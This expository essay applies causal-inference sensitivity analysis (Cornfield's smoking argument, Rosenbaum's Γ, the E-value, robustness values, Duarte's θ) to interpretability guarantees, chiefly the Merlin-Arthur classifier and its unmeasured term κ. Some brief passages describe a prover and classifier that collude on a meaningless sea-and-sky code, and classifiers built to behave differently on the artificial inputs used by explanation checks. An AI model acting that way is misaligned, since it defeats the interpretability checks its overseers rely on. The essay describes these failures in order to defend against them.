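# Sensitivity analysis for interpretability guarantees that rest on unverifiable data assumptions

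## What the guarantees promise and why some assumptions cannot be checked

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Most of their methods are heuristics, which give an explanation but no proof that it is right. A smaller group of methods comes with a guarantee, a proved or certified statement about the model or its explanation that holds under certain conditions. Some of those conditions concern the data, and for a few of them nobody knows how to check whether they are true.

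Statisticians who study cause and effect have faced this problem since at least the 1950s, and they usually respond with sensitivity analysis. They leave the assumption unproved and work out how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Applying sensitivity analysis to interpretability guarantees is still mostly a proposal.

### One guarantee, taken apart

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into boats and islands, and a second program explains each decision by selecting a small piece of the photograph. A good explanation would show a hull or a palm tree. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows that two programs trained together can instead settle on a code in which a patch of sea stands for "boat" and a patch of sky for "island". Accuracy is then excellent, but the explanations are worthless because sea and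 sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture.

Their remedy is to train the classifier, Arthur, against an adversary. Arthur receives a piece of the picture from either Merlin, a selector trained to elicit the right answer, or Morgana, a selector trained to elicit the wrong one. Arthur has no information about the sender and may answer "Don't know". Under the sea-and-sky code, Morgana can take a photograph of a boat, send its patch of sky, and get the answer "island". Training against Morgana therefore pushes Merlin towards pieces that actually separate the classes.

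On a test set, completeness measures how often Merlin's pieces lead Arthur to the right class, and soundness measures how rarely Morgana's pieces lead him to the wrong one. The paper proves that these two numbers give a lower bound on precision, the probability that a picture containing the selected piece belongs to the class the piece is meant to indicate.

The theorem also assumes that the test set is a faithful sample of the pictures that matter, that Morgana finds misleading pieces about as successfully as Merlin finds helpful ones, and that the data has a small asymmetric feature correlation (κ). This correlation measures how far a set of features is bunched into few inputs of one class but spread over many of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues write that they currently "cannot confirm" that κ is small for a dataset. The assumption matters because high completeness and soundness alone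 do not show that the selected features are informative. They construct a family of datasets in which both scores come arbitrarily close to perfect, even though each selected feature is equally likely to come from either class.

### Estimands, circuits and faithfulness

In statistics, a claim's estimand is the exact quantity the claim is about. In the example, the estimand is precision averaged over the whole population of pictures. Completeness and soundness are different quantities that can be measured, and the assumptions connect them to the estimand.

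Other guarantees concern circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, said to produce a given behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure. Researchers define the behaviour by a set of example inputs (a concept dataset) and look for a small set of components that recovers the model's performance on them. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces what the full model does. To test it, researchers replace the activity of every component outside the circuit with fixed values and compare the resulting output with the full model's.

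Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn that test into a certificate. They pick some sample inputs, draw a small region around each, and use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays within a stated tolerance of the model's output everywhere in those regions. The estimand is the worst-case gap over a region rather than the usual average gap over a dataset, and the two can differ greatly. In their experiments on vision models, very small perturbations made circuits found by older, sampling-based methods unfaithful.

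Even a perfect faithfulness score shows only that a proposed mechanism is consistent with the model's behaviour. "Validation is not identification", as Lin and Liu (2026) put it in *Position*, so claiming that this mechanism is the cause requires a further assumption. One such assumption is that replacing a component's activity does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

### Three ways to be uncheckable

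People say that an assumption "cannot be checked" in at least three situations, and the remedies differ.

Some assumptions cannot be checked with any amount of the available kind of data. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. One component alone reproduces the network's output on every input. So does a pair of other components, and so does a certain set of three. A researcher can run all four possible inputs and still not know which circuit to call the explanation. Unmeasured confounding, the classic problem of causal inference, also cannot be resolved by collecting more of the same kind of data.

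In other cases, complete knowledge of the data distribution would settle the question in principle, but the computation is infeasible. The value of κ is a maximum over all possible sets of features. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that some searches are easy, as in a census dataset with 14 variables, where there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them and Morgana can try every one. But each of those choices gives a single feature, and κ ranges over sets of features, so one person's record alone gives $2^{3432}$ sets, a number with more than a thousand digits. Enumerating them all is infeasible, though a better algorithm or a good upper bound might still be practical.

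Finally, the relevant data may not exist yet. A guarantee proved for a test set, or for regions around chosen inputs, extends to a deployed system only if the inputs it receives resemble the ones examined. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which certifies the stability of circuits, states that its guarantees are relative to "a specific threat model and concept dataset". Operators can log the inputs once the system is running and compare them with the ones examined, but this check may come too late to be useful.

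Only the confounding and toy-network cases are untestable in the strict sense used in causal inference. The data hold no information about the assumption in those cases, so the plausible range for its failure has to come from outside knowledge. When the obstacle is computing time or data that are not yet available, partial evidence can narrow the range, and an analyst who treats the quantity as unconstrained ignores that evidence. The categories also overlap. For next year's data, κ would take too long to compute and cannot yet be observed.

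### Smoking, lung cancer and the hidden gene

An observational study compares people who chose an exposure with people who did not. A confounder is a factor that influences both the exposure and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. A randomised trial assigns the exposure at random, which on average balances the groups on every other factor, measured or not, but it would be unethical to assign people to smoke cigarettes.

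The formal version of "no unmeasured confounding" uses potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the outcome a person would have if they smoked, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome the same person would have if they did not. $T$ records whether the person actually smokes, and $X$ is the set of characteristics the researchers measured. The assumption, called unconfoundedness, is that $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are independent of $T$ given $X$. Researchers observe only one of the two outcomes for each person. A larger study adds more observed outcomes but none of the missing ones, which is why Franks, D'Amour and Feller (2019), in *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications*, describe the data as "uninformative" about the missing outcomes.

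In the 1950s, several large studies found that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at roughly nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that smoking and cancer might both be "influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". No dataset of the time could rule this out. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues responded by asking how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain this difference.

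The algebra is short. Suppose smoking does nothing and a gene does all the work. Let $p_1$ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and $p_0$ the share of non-smokers; let $r_1$ be the lung cancer risk with the gene and $r_0$ the risk without it. The studies would then have observed a relative risk of

$$RR = \frac{p_1 r_1 + (1-p_1)\,r_0}{p_0 r_1 + (1-p_0)\,r_0}.$$

If people without the gene never got lung cancer ($r_0 = 0$), $RR$ would equal $p_1/p_0$. Any risk among non-carriers pulls the ratio closer to one, so $RR$ cannot exceed $p_1/p_0$. It cannot exceed $r_1/r_0$ either, because the numerator is at most $r_1$ and the denominator is at least $r_0$. The gene can therefore produce a ninefold association only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer at least ninefold.

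These conditions are hard to meet. Suppose 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene that raises the risk of cancer twentyfold. The formula then gives $12.4/2.9$, or about 4.3, less than half of what Fisher's hypothesis had to explain. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried the gene, the prevalence required among smokers would exceed 100%.

Cornfield and colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested", and later data supported their conclusion. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, revisit a study of 36,975 smokers, each matched to a non-smoker, which found a mortality ratio of 9.17. To explain this ratio, even at the lower end of its confidence interval, the gene would have to be about five times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. They also report that geneticists eventually found a variant that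 affects both smoking and lung cancer. Fisher was therefore right that such a gene exists, but two copies of it raise the odds of lung cancer by a factor of only 1.7 at a given level of smoking.

The inequality was only part of the case. It showed that a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the association, and people who knew the biology then had to judge whether that was believable. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, recounts that the 1959 paper also weighed animal experiments, dose-response patterns (heavy smokers had about sixty times the risk) and possible flaws in each study design. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds that the argument was stronger because its authors had already considered age, sex, urban residence and diagnostic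 practice.

The hidden gene looks implausible when risks are compared as ratios, but less so when they are compared as differences, because lung cancer was rare enough that the absolute difference in risk was tiny. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) gives a difference of 0.012 percentage points for one famous British study. The matching condition requires only that the gene's prevalence differ between the groups by at least that much, which rules out almost nothing.

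The same reasoning can also undermine a finding. Several observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects against cardiovascular disease, but later randomised trials found the opposite. Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, note that a hidden factor associated with the therapy at an odds ratio of just 1.13 would have been enough to explain the apparent benefit, though there is still some controversy about the true effect.

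### What counts as a sensitivity analysis

Drug regulators have made sensitivity analysis official in ICH E9(R1), a guideline on the statistics of clinical trials. The International Council for Harmonisation adopted it in November 2019, according to ECRIN's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). The edition published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses intended to "explore the robustness of inferences from the main estimator" (the method of calculation) when its modelling assumptions fail or the data have limitations. Under the guideline, trial sponsors should plan these analyses in advance, keep the estimand fixed, and be wary of changing several assumptions at once, since nobody can then tell which one changed the result. The guideline mentions tipping point analysis, which searches for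 the departure from the assumptions at which the interpretation changes. If sponsors cannot investigate the departures thoroughly, the combination of estimand and method may be unacceptable for decisions.

That definition covers both statistical modelling assumptions, such as whether a particular regression curve suits the data, and causal assumptions. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*. An analyst can test how well a curve fits the data, but whether the researchers measured every relevant confounder is, in Díaz and colleagues' words, "impossible to learn from data".

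Franks and colleagues distinguish sensitivity analysis from model checking more sharply, and show how easily an analyst can do the second while intending the first. In their example, the analyst worries about a hidden yes-or-no confounder and assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve within each hidden group. The analyst uses the distance between the two curves as a sensitivity parameter, which is a number that measures how badly an assumption fails and that the analyst varies because the data cannot determine it. Here, however, the data do constrain the parameter, because two well-separated bell curves produce two humps in the observed outcomes, and most settings therefore fit the data visibly badly. The analyst is testing a bell-curve model while believing that they are exploring an untestable assumption, and might even "reject" unconfoundedness solely because they assumed bell curves.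 In a clean sensitivity analysis, every setting of the parameter fits the observed data equally well, and only subject knowledge can rank them.

κ is hard to classify by this standard because it is a property of the data distribution, and the data provide some evidence about it. Wäldchen and colleagues compared their bound with direct estimates of precision on pairs of handwritten digits, and the bound was below the estimate every time. This comparison counts as model checking because it could have failed. However, it is weaker evidence for a small κ than it may seem, since precision would also stay above the bound if κ were large but Merlin had never found the features that make it large.

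Machine-learning researchers often use "sensitivity" differently, to mean how a model's output responds when its inputs or settings change. This sense covers input attribution methods, which identify the parts of an input that influence an output, and hyperparameter sensitivity, which Barez and colleagues define as the gap between the best and worst results across a range of settings, divided by the average. In these analyses, the researcher can change a pixel or a setting and run the model again. Cornfield and colleagues could not change the strength of Fisher's gene and observe the result, so they had to assume a value and calculate what would follow from it.

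## How causal inference reports a result under an untestable assumption

Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong a hidden gene would have to be to explain the whole link between smoking and lung cancer. Statisticians have since built broader tools that calculate what values an effect could take if the assumption fails by a given amount. The tools differ mainly in how much the analyst has to assume, and one invented study can illustrate most of them. In a very large population, half the people take a treatment. The recovery rate is 60% among them and 40% among everyone else. If nothing confounds the comparison, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

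### Assuming nothing about the missing outcomes

The estimand is the average treatment effect, which is the recovery rate if everyone took the treatment minus the recovery rate if nobody did. The study measures each rate in only half of the participants. Anywhere from none to all of the untreated would have recovered with the treatment, so the recovery rate under treatment is at least 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 and at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. By the same reasoning, the rate without treatment is between 0.2 and 0.7. The effect is therefore between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the study cannot show whether the treatment helps or harms.

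Statisticians call these two limits no-assumption bounds because they give the range that remains when the analyst drops the untestable assumption. This range is an identified set, which is the set of all values compatible with the evidence and the assumptions the analyst keeps. James Robins and Charles Manski derived the bounds independently in 1989 and 1990, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014). Despite their name, the bounds still require that the outcome have known limits and that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome.

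For a yes-or-no outcome, the interval is always exactly 1 wide. Before the study, the effect could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data rule out half of that range. The interval also always contains zero, since each person's missing outcome might equal the observed one. A larger sample locates the two ends more precisely but does not bring them closer together. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them as too conservative.

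A qualitative assumption can narrow the interval a great deal. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study in which 1,400 HIV patients chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not. In each group 500 patients died, so the death rate was 36% with the drug and 83% without it. Without further assumptions, the drug's effect on the death rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. If the patients who chose AZT were at least as sick as the others, and so would have died at least as often under the same treatment, the upper bound drops to −0.48 and the drug must have prevented deaths. The data cannot test this assumption, but a doctor may know whether it is reasonable.

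Some restrictions never show the direction of an effect, however tight the analyst makes them. Peña (2021), in *Simple Yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, asks the analyst for the highest and lowest probability of the outcome in any hidden subgroup, exposed or unexposed. In data on smoking and deaths from all causes, the observed risk ratio was 1.28. With the tightest settings that the data allow, the true ratio lies between 1.00 and 1.28. With the loosest, it lies between 0.12 and 14.9, which are the no-assumption bounds. Every interval in between includes 1, the value for no effect, because the analyst has put no limit on how strongly the hidden factor is associated with smoking.

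### Capping the failure with one number

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed limiting exactly that link. His method suits matched pairs, in which one person took the treatment, the other did not, and the two share the same measured characteristics. If there is no hidden confounding, either member of the pair was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) caps the departure from this: one member's odds of treatment may be at most Γ times the other's. Given that exactly one of them took the treatment, the probability that it was a particular member lies between

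$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

At Γ = 1 both limits are one half. At Γ = 2 the probability can be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and the limits approach 0 and 1 as Γ grows.

The analyst then tests whether the treatment has any effect, using the least favourable probabilities in the range. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the treated person did better in 65 of them. If the treatment does nothing and Γ = 1, this is like tossing a fair coin 100 times and getting 65 heads. The probability of 65 or more heads is below 0.2%. At Γ = 1.5, the person in each pair who was going to do better anyway might have had a 60% chance of being the treated one. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability of 65 or more heads is above 15%. The result stops being statistically significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.3.

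*A First Course in Causal Inference* applies the same kind of test to matched data from a job-training programme. The p-value is 0.002 at Γ = 1 and 0.011 at Γ = 1.1, and it exceeds 0.05 once Γ reaches about 1.23. A fairly mild hidden difference between paired people could therefore account for the finding. The critical Γ also depends on sample size, because the test accounts for both chance and bias. With 1,000 pairs and the same 65% success rate, it would be about 1.7 instead of 1.3.

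Many studies have no matched pairs. For these, Zhiqiang Tan introduced the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. Its parameter Λ (lambda) compares two probabilities. One is $e(x)$, the probability of treatment among people with measured characteristics $x$, which researchers can estimate. The other is $e(x,y)$, the probability among people who have those characteristics and also have potential outcome $y$, which they cannot. As Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, define the model, the odds ratio between them has to satisfy

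$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,y)\,/\,(1-e(x,y))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

Λ = 1 means no unmeasured confounding, and an infinite Λ allows any amount of it. The analyst need not specify what the hidden factors are, how many there are, or how they influence treatment choice. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) calls the model "nonparametric" for this reason.

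The bounds in the invented study need only arithmetic. Let $q$ be the share of untreated people who would have recovered with the treatment. Because half the population took the treatment, the model requires both $0.6/q$ and $0.4/(1-q)$ to lie between 1/Λ and Λ. At Λ = 1.5, $q$ must therefore lie between 0.40 and 0.73, whereas without the assumption it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same calculation for the treated group bounds the share who would have recovered without the treatment, and the two ranges together bound the effect. The interval widens with Λ as follows.

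| Λ | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.28 | 0.52 |
| No limit | −0.40 | 0.60 |

The conclusion that the treatment helps holds for Λ below 1.5. This is its breakdown value, the smallest failure of the assumption at which a conclusion no longer holds. This value corresponds to a scenario in which the treatment does nothing, half the population would recover in any case, and those people take the treatment with odds of 3 to 2 while everyone else takes it with odds of 2 to 3.

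Real studies measure many characteristics in a limited sample. Analysts commonly weight each treated person by one over their probability of treatment, so that those who were unlikely to be treated count for more. The marginal sensitivity model lets each weight vary within a band, and Zhao and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the lowest and highest weighted averages. Repeating the calculation on resampled data adds a margin for sampling error at both ends of this range.

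The same number means different things for Γ and Λ. Rosenbaum's Γ limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same measured characteristics, while Λ limits how far either person's odds can be from the average for people like them. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) sets out the difference formally. In the scenario above, one kind of person has odds a factor of 1.5 above the average and the other a factor of 1.5 below it, so their odds differ by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

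### The bounding factor and the E-value

Γ and Λ limit how strongly a hidden factor can be related to the treatment but not how strongly it can be related to the outcome. If the analyst is willing to limit both relationships, a weaker bound on each can be enough to support the result.

Fisher's gene shows how. Keep the earlier symbols, $p$ for the gene's prevalence and $r$ for the risk of disease, and write $RR_{EU} = p_1/p_0$ for the link between exposure and hidden factor, and $RR_{UD} = r_1/r_0$ for the link between hidden factor and disease. If the exposure itself does nothing, dividing the earlier formula for the observed risk ratio by $r_0$ gives

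$$RR = \frac{1 + p_1\,(RR_{UD}-1)}{1 + \dfrac{p_1}{RR_{EU}}\,(RR_{UD}-1)}.$$

For fixed values of the two links, this ratio rises with $p_1$, so it is largest when every exposed person carries the gene. Setting $p_1 = 1$ and simplifying gives

$$RR \;\le\; \frac{RR_{EU}\times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the bounding factor, the largest risk ratio that the hidden factor could produce by itself. In the earlier example, the gene was six times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and raised the risk twentyfold, so its bounding factor is 120/25 = 4.8. It actually produced a ratio of 4.3, because only 60% of the smokers carried it.

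Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved the inequality for any hidden factor or group of factors, with $RR_{EU}$ and $RR_{UD}$ redefined as the largest ratios between any of their categories. They also extended it to exposures that do have an effect, showing that the true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the bounding factor. In one of their examples, the observed ratio is 2.1 and its confidence interval is 1.4 to 3.1. If $RR_{EU}$ and $RR_{UD}$ are both 2, the bounding factor is 1.33, so the true ratio is at least 1.58 and the lower confidence limit is 1.05, still above 1. If they are 2.5 and 3.5, the bounding factor is 1.75. The estimate then falls to 1.20 and the lower limit to 0.8, so the study no longer shows an effect with confidence.

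The "without assumptions" in their title applies only to some statements, as they point out. An analyst can say that a confounder's two links must satisfy the inequality to explain away a given association without assuming anything about the confounder. But saying that the true ratio is at least 1.58 requires assuming that neither link exceeds 2.

The E-value reduces the two links to one number by supposing them equal. Call the common value $w$. The bounding factor becomes $w^2/(2w-1)$, and the hidden factor can explain the observed ratio only if this is at least $RR$. Setting the two equal gives the quadratic $w^2 - 2RR\,w + RR = 0$, and its larger root is

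$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For $RR = 2$, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor whose links to the exposure and the outcome are both below 3.41 cannot account for a doubling of risk. If only one link is below 3.41, the factor can still account for it when the other link is strong enough. For example, if the first link is 2.5, the second has to be at least 6. If either link is 2 or less, the factor cannot account for the doubling however strong the other link is, which is Cornfield's original condition.

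*A First Course in Causal Inference* uses a large American study from 1958 in which smoking had a risk ratio of 10.73 for lung cancer. Cornfield's condition requires both links to be at least 10.73. The stronger condition also requires at least one of them to reach the E-value, which is 20.95. At the lower confidence limit of 8.02, the E-value is still 15.52.

In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) recommend reporting the E-value for both the estimate and the confidence limit nearest to no effect. They compare two hypothetical studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, one with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.33 and the other from 1.12 to 1.24. Most readers would treat these results much alike. The E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, and hidden factors of strength 1.24 are considerably more common than those of strength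 1.49.

A confounder that reaches the E-value on both links does not necessarily explain away the result. The calculation assumes the hidden factor is distributed in the most damaging way possible, and a real factor will often bias the result less, especially if it is rare in both groups. With several hidden factors, however, each link compares the most extreme combinations of all of them, so a value of 5 that seems implausible for one factor may be quite plausible for age, income, health and country together. Because the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, critics dispute whether readers learn anything new from it.

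### The robustness value in regression

Risk ratios suit yes-or-no outcomes. Social scientists more often fit a linear regression, where the natural measure of a confounder's strength is how much variation it explains. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, built a sensitivity analysis on this measure, partly because so few researchers were doing one. They found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that described a strategy other than a randomised experiment for identifying causal effects. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

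The method needs two sensitivity parameters. $R^2_D$ is the share of variation in the treatment that the hidden factor explains, after the regression has accounted for the measured variables. $R^2_Y$ is the corresponding share for the outcome, after accounting for the treatment as well. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the accompanying software, give a formula for the bias that the hidden factor causes. Dividing it by the estimate itself gives

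$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{|\text{estimate}|} = \frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_D}{1-R^2_D}}, \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}},$$

where $t$ is the estimate divided by its standard error and $df$ is the number of degrees of freedom (roughly, observations minus fitted coefficients). Both appear in an ordinary regression table, so a reader can do the calculation for a published paper whose authors did not.

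The robustness value comes from the same move as the E-value. Suppose that both shares equal $v$, and ask how large $v$ must be for the bias to cancel the whole estimate. The condition is $v^2/(1-v) = f^2$, and solving it gives

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate their method with a survey of refugees from Darfur, asking whether being injured in attacks on their villages made people more or less willing to make peace. Hazlett had argued that, within a village, attackers singled out women but were otherwise indiscriminate, so a regression that accounts for village and sex should be enough to estimate the effect. A sceptic could answer that people who lived near the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes to peace.

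In the regression, injury is associated with more support for peace. In a worked example, the software's sensitivity analysis gives an estimate of 0.097, with $t$ = 4.18 and a robustness value of 13.9%. To reduce the estimate to zero, living near the centre would therefore have to explain at least 13.9% of the leftover variation in injury, in attitudes, or in both. A factor explaining 7.6% of each would make the estimate statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

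*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that, as with the E-value, a hidden factor weakly related to either the treatment or the outcome must be strongly related to the other to explain away the result. If the hidden factor explained all the leftover variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the variation in injury, which is the share of the variation in attitudes that injury itself explains. Cinelli and colleagues add that the results also hold for groups of confounders and for confounders that act non-linearly, because a single factor with the same explanatory power causes the most bias.

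### Relaxing any stated assumption

These tools all deal with unmeasured confounding, but causal studies also rest on other untestable assumptions. One common design uses an instrument, a random nudge towards the treatment, and assumes that the nudge affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) extends the robustness value to instruments, and to a design that uses measured stand-ins for the hidden confounder, so that researchers can compare how fragile the approaches are.

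*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) proposes a more general framework that measures every violation on the same scale, as the share of the population for which an assumption may fail. The parameter θ sets the maximum share. At θ = 0 the assumption holds for everyone, and at θ = 1 the analyst drops it entirely.

The method sorts people into types by how they would respond to treatment. With a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, there are four types: people who recover with or without treatment, people who recover in neither case, people the treatment helps and people it harms. The observed data and the remaining assumptions become equations in the shares of each type, and the cap on violations adds one more condition. An optimisation program then finds the smallest and largest effects that satisfy all these constraints. Repeating this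 for several values of θ shows how the identified set grows.

When an assumption concerns individuals, such as "nobody does the opposite of what the nudge encourages", its violators are straightforward to count. Unconfoundedness is a property of a whole population, so it has no individual violators. Duarte therefore imagines the population as a mixture of one part in which the treatment is unrelated to how people would respond and another in which the relationship can be anything. θ caps the size of the second part, which need not correspond to any group a researcher could identify.

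In the invented study, Duarte's formulas give a breakdown value of one sixth. This corresponds to a scenario in which a sixth of the population would recover whatever happened, and all of these people take the treatment. Among the remaining treated people, the recovery rate is 40%, the same as among the untreated. In this scenario, the treatment has no effect, and the people who would have recovered anyway account for the whole difference in recovery rates.

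Duarte applies the method to the claim that going from A-levels (British school-leaving exams) to an undergraduate degree made people about 10 percentage points less likely to vote Leave in the Brexit referendum. Assuming no confounding, the estimate from 13,229 survey respondents is −0.103. The no-assumption bounds are −0.568 and 0.432. The effect stays negative as long as less than 6.52% of the population is confounded, or less than 5.75% after allowing for sampling error. Whether this is robust depends on how much of the population could plausibly be confounded, and region or personal connections could easily influence both education and voting.

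The second application is more fragile. In an American experiment, researchers sent some voters a message saying that the researchers would tell their neighbours whether they had voted. A later study used the message as an instrument to estimate whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. Among people who voted because of the message, the estimated effect is 12.4 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the message stopped nobody from voting, which is doubtful for something so intrusive. If as few as 1.01% of voters stayed home because of it, the sign of the effect is no longer certain, even with 229,435 observations. This threshold is low because the message raised turnout at the later election by only about one percentage point, so a similar share of voters who stayed home because of the message could account for the increase.

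The framework is general, but it handles only variables with a limited number of categories, so an analyst has to divide a continuous outcome, such as income, into bands. The bounds are exact only if the optimisation program finds the true extremes rather than a good solution nearby.

### The common recipe

Apart from the no-assumption bounds, which have nothing to vary, these methods follow the same four steps.

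1. Name the estimand, and state the conclusion about it that matters.
2. Relax the untestable assumption by a parameter, with one value at which the assumption holds exactly.
3. Bound the estimand at each value of the parameter.
4. Find the breakdown value, at which the bounds first admit a contrary conclusion.

The conclusion in the first step can be that the effect exceeds a chosen size, not just that some effect exists. For an observed risk ratio of 2.5, Ding and VanderWeele calculate that a confounder needs at least one link of 4.44 or more to remove the association entirely, but only 2.72 or more to reduce it to 1.5. If a treatment is worthwhile only when the risk ratio exceeds 1.5, the relevant threshold is 2.72.

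In the second step, the parameter θ should set the maximum size of the failure, not its exact size. Raising the maximum can only add possibilities, so the identified sets are nested and the bounds never tighten as θ grows. Duarte points out that the sets for exact shares of violators are not nested in general. A conclusion could then fail at a share of 5% and hold again at 8%, so no single breakdown value would describe where it fails.

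Loose bounds in the third step make the breakdown value too low, so a result looks more fragile than it is. This error is conservative, but it can lead researchers to discard a sound finding. The bounds are also estimated from a sample, so the breakdown value has sampling error. Duarte's 5.75% and the E-value for a confidence limit both account for this sampling error.

Breakdown values from different tools are not comparable, even for the same data. The invented study gives four different numbers for the conclusion that the treatment helps.

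| Tool | What the number measures | If the assumption holds | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sensitivity model | How far a person's odds of treatment differ from the average for similar people | 1 | 1.5 |
| E-value | Risk ratios linking the hidden factor to treatment and to outcome | 1 | 2.37 |
| Robustness value | Share of leftover variation explained, in treatment and in outcome | 0% | 18.4% |
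| Duarte's θ | Share of the population in which confounding is unrestricted | 0% | 16.7% |

An E-value of 2.37 and a Λ of 1.5 both describe the same 60% and 40% recovery rates, so the larger number is no more reassuring. The sensible scale is one on which somebody can argue about what is plausible. A doctor may have a view on whether any unrecorded illness more than doubles the chance of treatment, but none on what share of the leftover variation it explains. Cinelli and Hazlett treat that argument as the second half of any sensitivity analysis, and it depends on knowing how the data came about.

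## A guarantee for selected features and its unmeasured term

In most causal studies, the analyst has to supply a number, such as Γ or Λ, for how badly the untestable assumption fails. The theorem about Arthur, Merlin and Morgana already contains such a number, the asymmetric feature correlation κ. Wäldchen and colleagues include κ in the formula for their lower bound on precision, so a reader can see how much the bound depends on it.

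### Why researchers cannot simply measure precision

With very simple data, a researcher can take the piece Merlin selected, find every other picture that contains it, and count how many belong to the right class. In more complex data, a piece large enough to indicate the class will almost certainly appear in only one picture, so there are no other pictures to count.

The usual alternative is to model the data distribution. The researcher keeps the selected piece of the picture, fills in the rest many times, and checks how often the classifier's output stays the same. The result depends on how the gaps are filled, and Wäldchen and colleagues describe two ways that filling them goes wrong.

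The cruder method fills the unselected pixels with random noise, as if every pixel were independent of the others. If the selected region of an all-black image is shaped like a cat, the result is a black cat on a noisy background, and the classifier detects a cat even though the original image contains none.

A generative model, which learns to produce realistic pictures, avoids that error but makes a worse one. It often learns from the same dataset as the classifier and picks up the same biases. Suppose every ship in the dataset is on water, and the classifier has learned to recognise the water instead of the ship. To test the explanation "ship", a researcher keeps only the ship and has the generative model fill in the rest of the picture. The model fills in water, so the classifier answers correctly and the explanation passes the test, even though the classifier doesn't use the ship. A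 picture of the ship in dry dock would expose the mistake, but the generative model is unlikely to produce one because its training data contains no such pictures.

Wäldchen and colleagues know of no method that bounds how far such a model is from the true distribution. Dishonest developers can also exploit the difference by building a classifier that discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that many explanation methods generate. The Merlin-Arthur approach avoids both problems because it uses only real test pictures and never models the distribution.

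### How Morgana breaks a code

The names come from the theory of interactive proofs, where Merlin, a powerful but untrusted prover, tries to convince Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power. In the classifier, Arthur is a neural network that receives only the selected pixels and gives a probability for each class and for "Don't know". Merlin and Morgana each select a limited number of pixels. They can be neural networks or search procedures that start afresh on each picture.

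The sea-and-sky code fails once Morgana starts sending Arthur the sky from photographs of boats. He cannot tell her pieces from Merlin's, so his only protection is to answer "Don't know" to any piece of sea or sky. Merlin can then no longer use sea and sky, so he switches to pieces that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as a hull or a palm tree.

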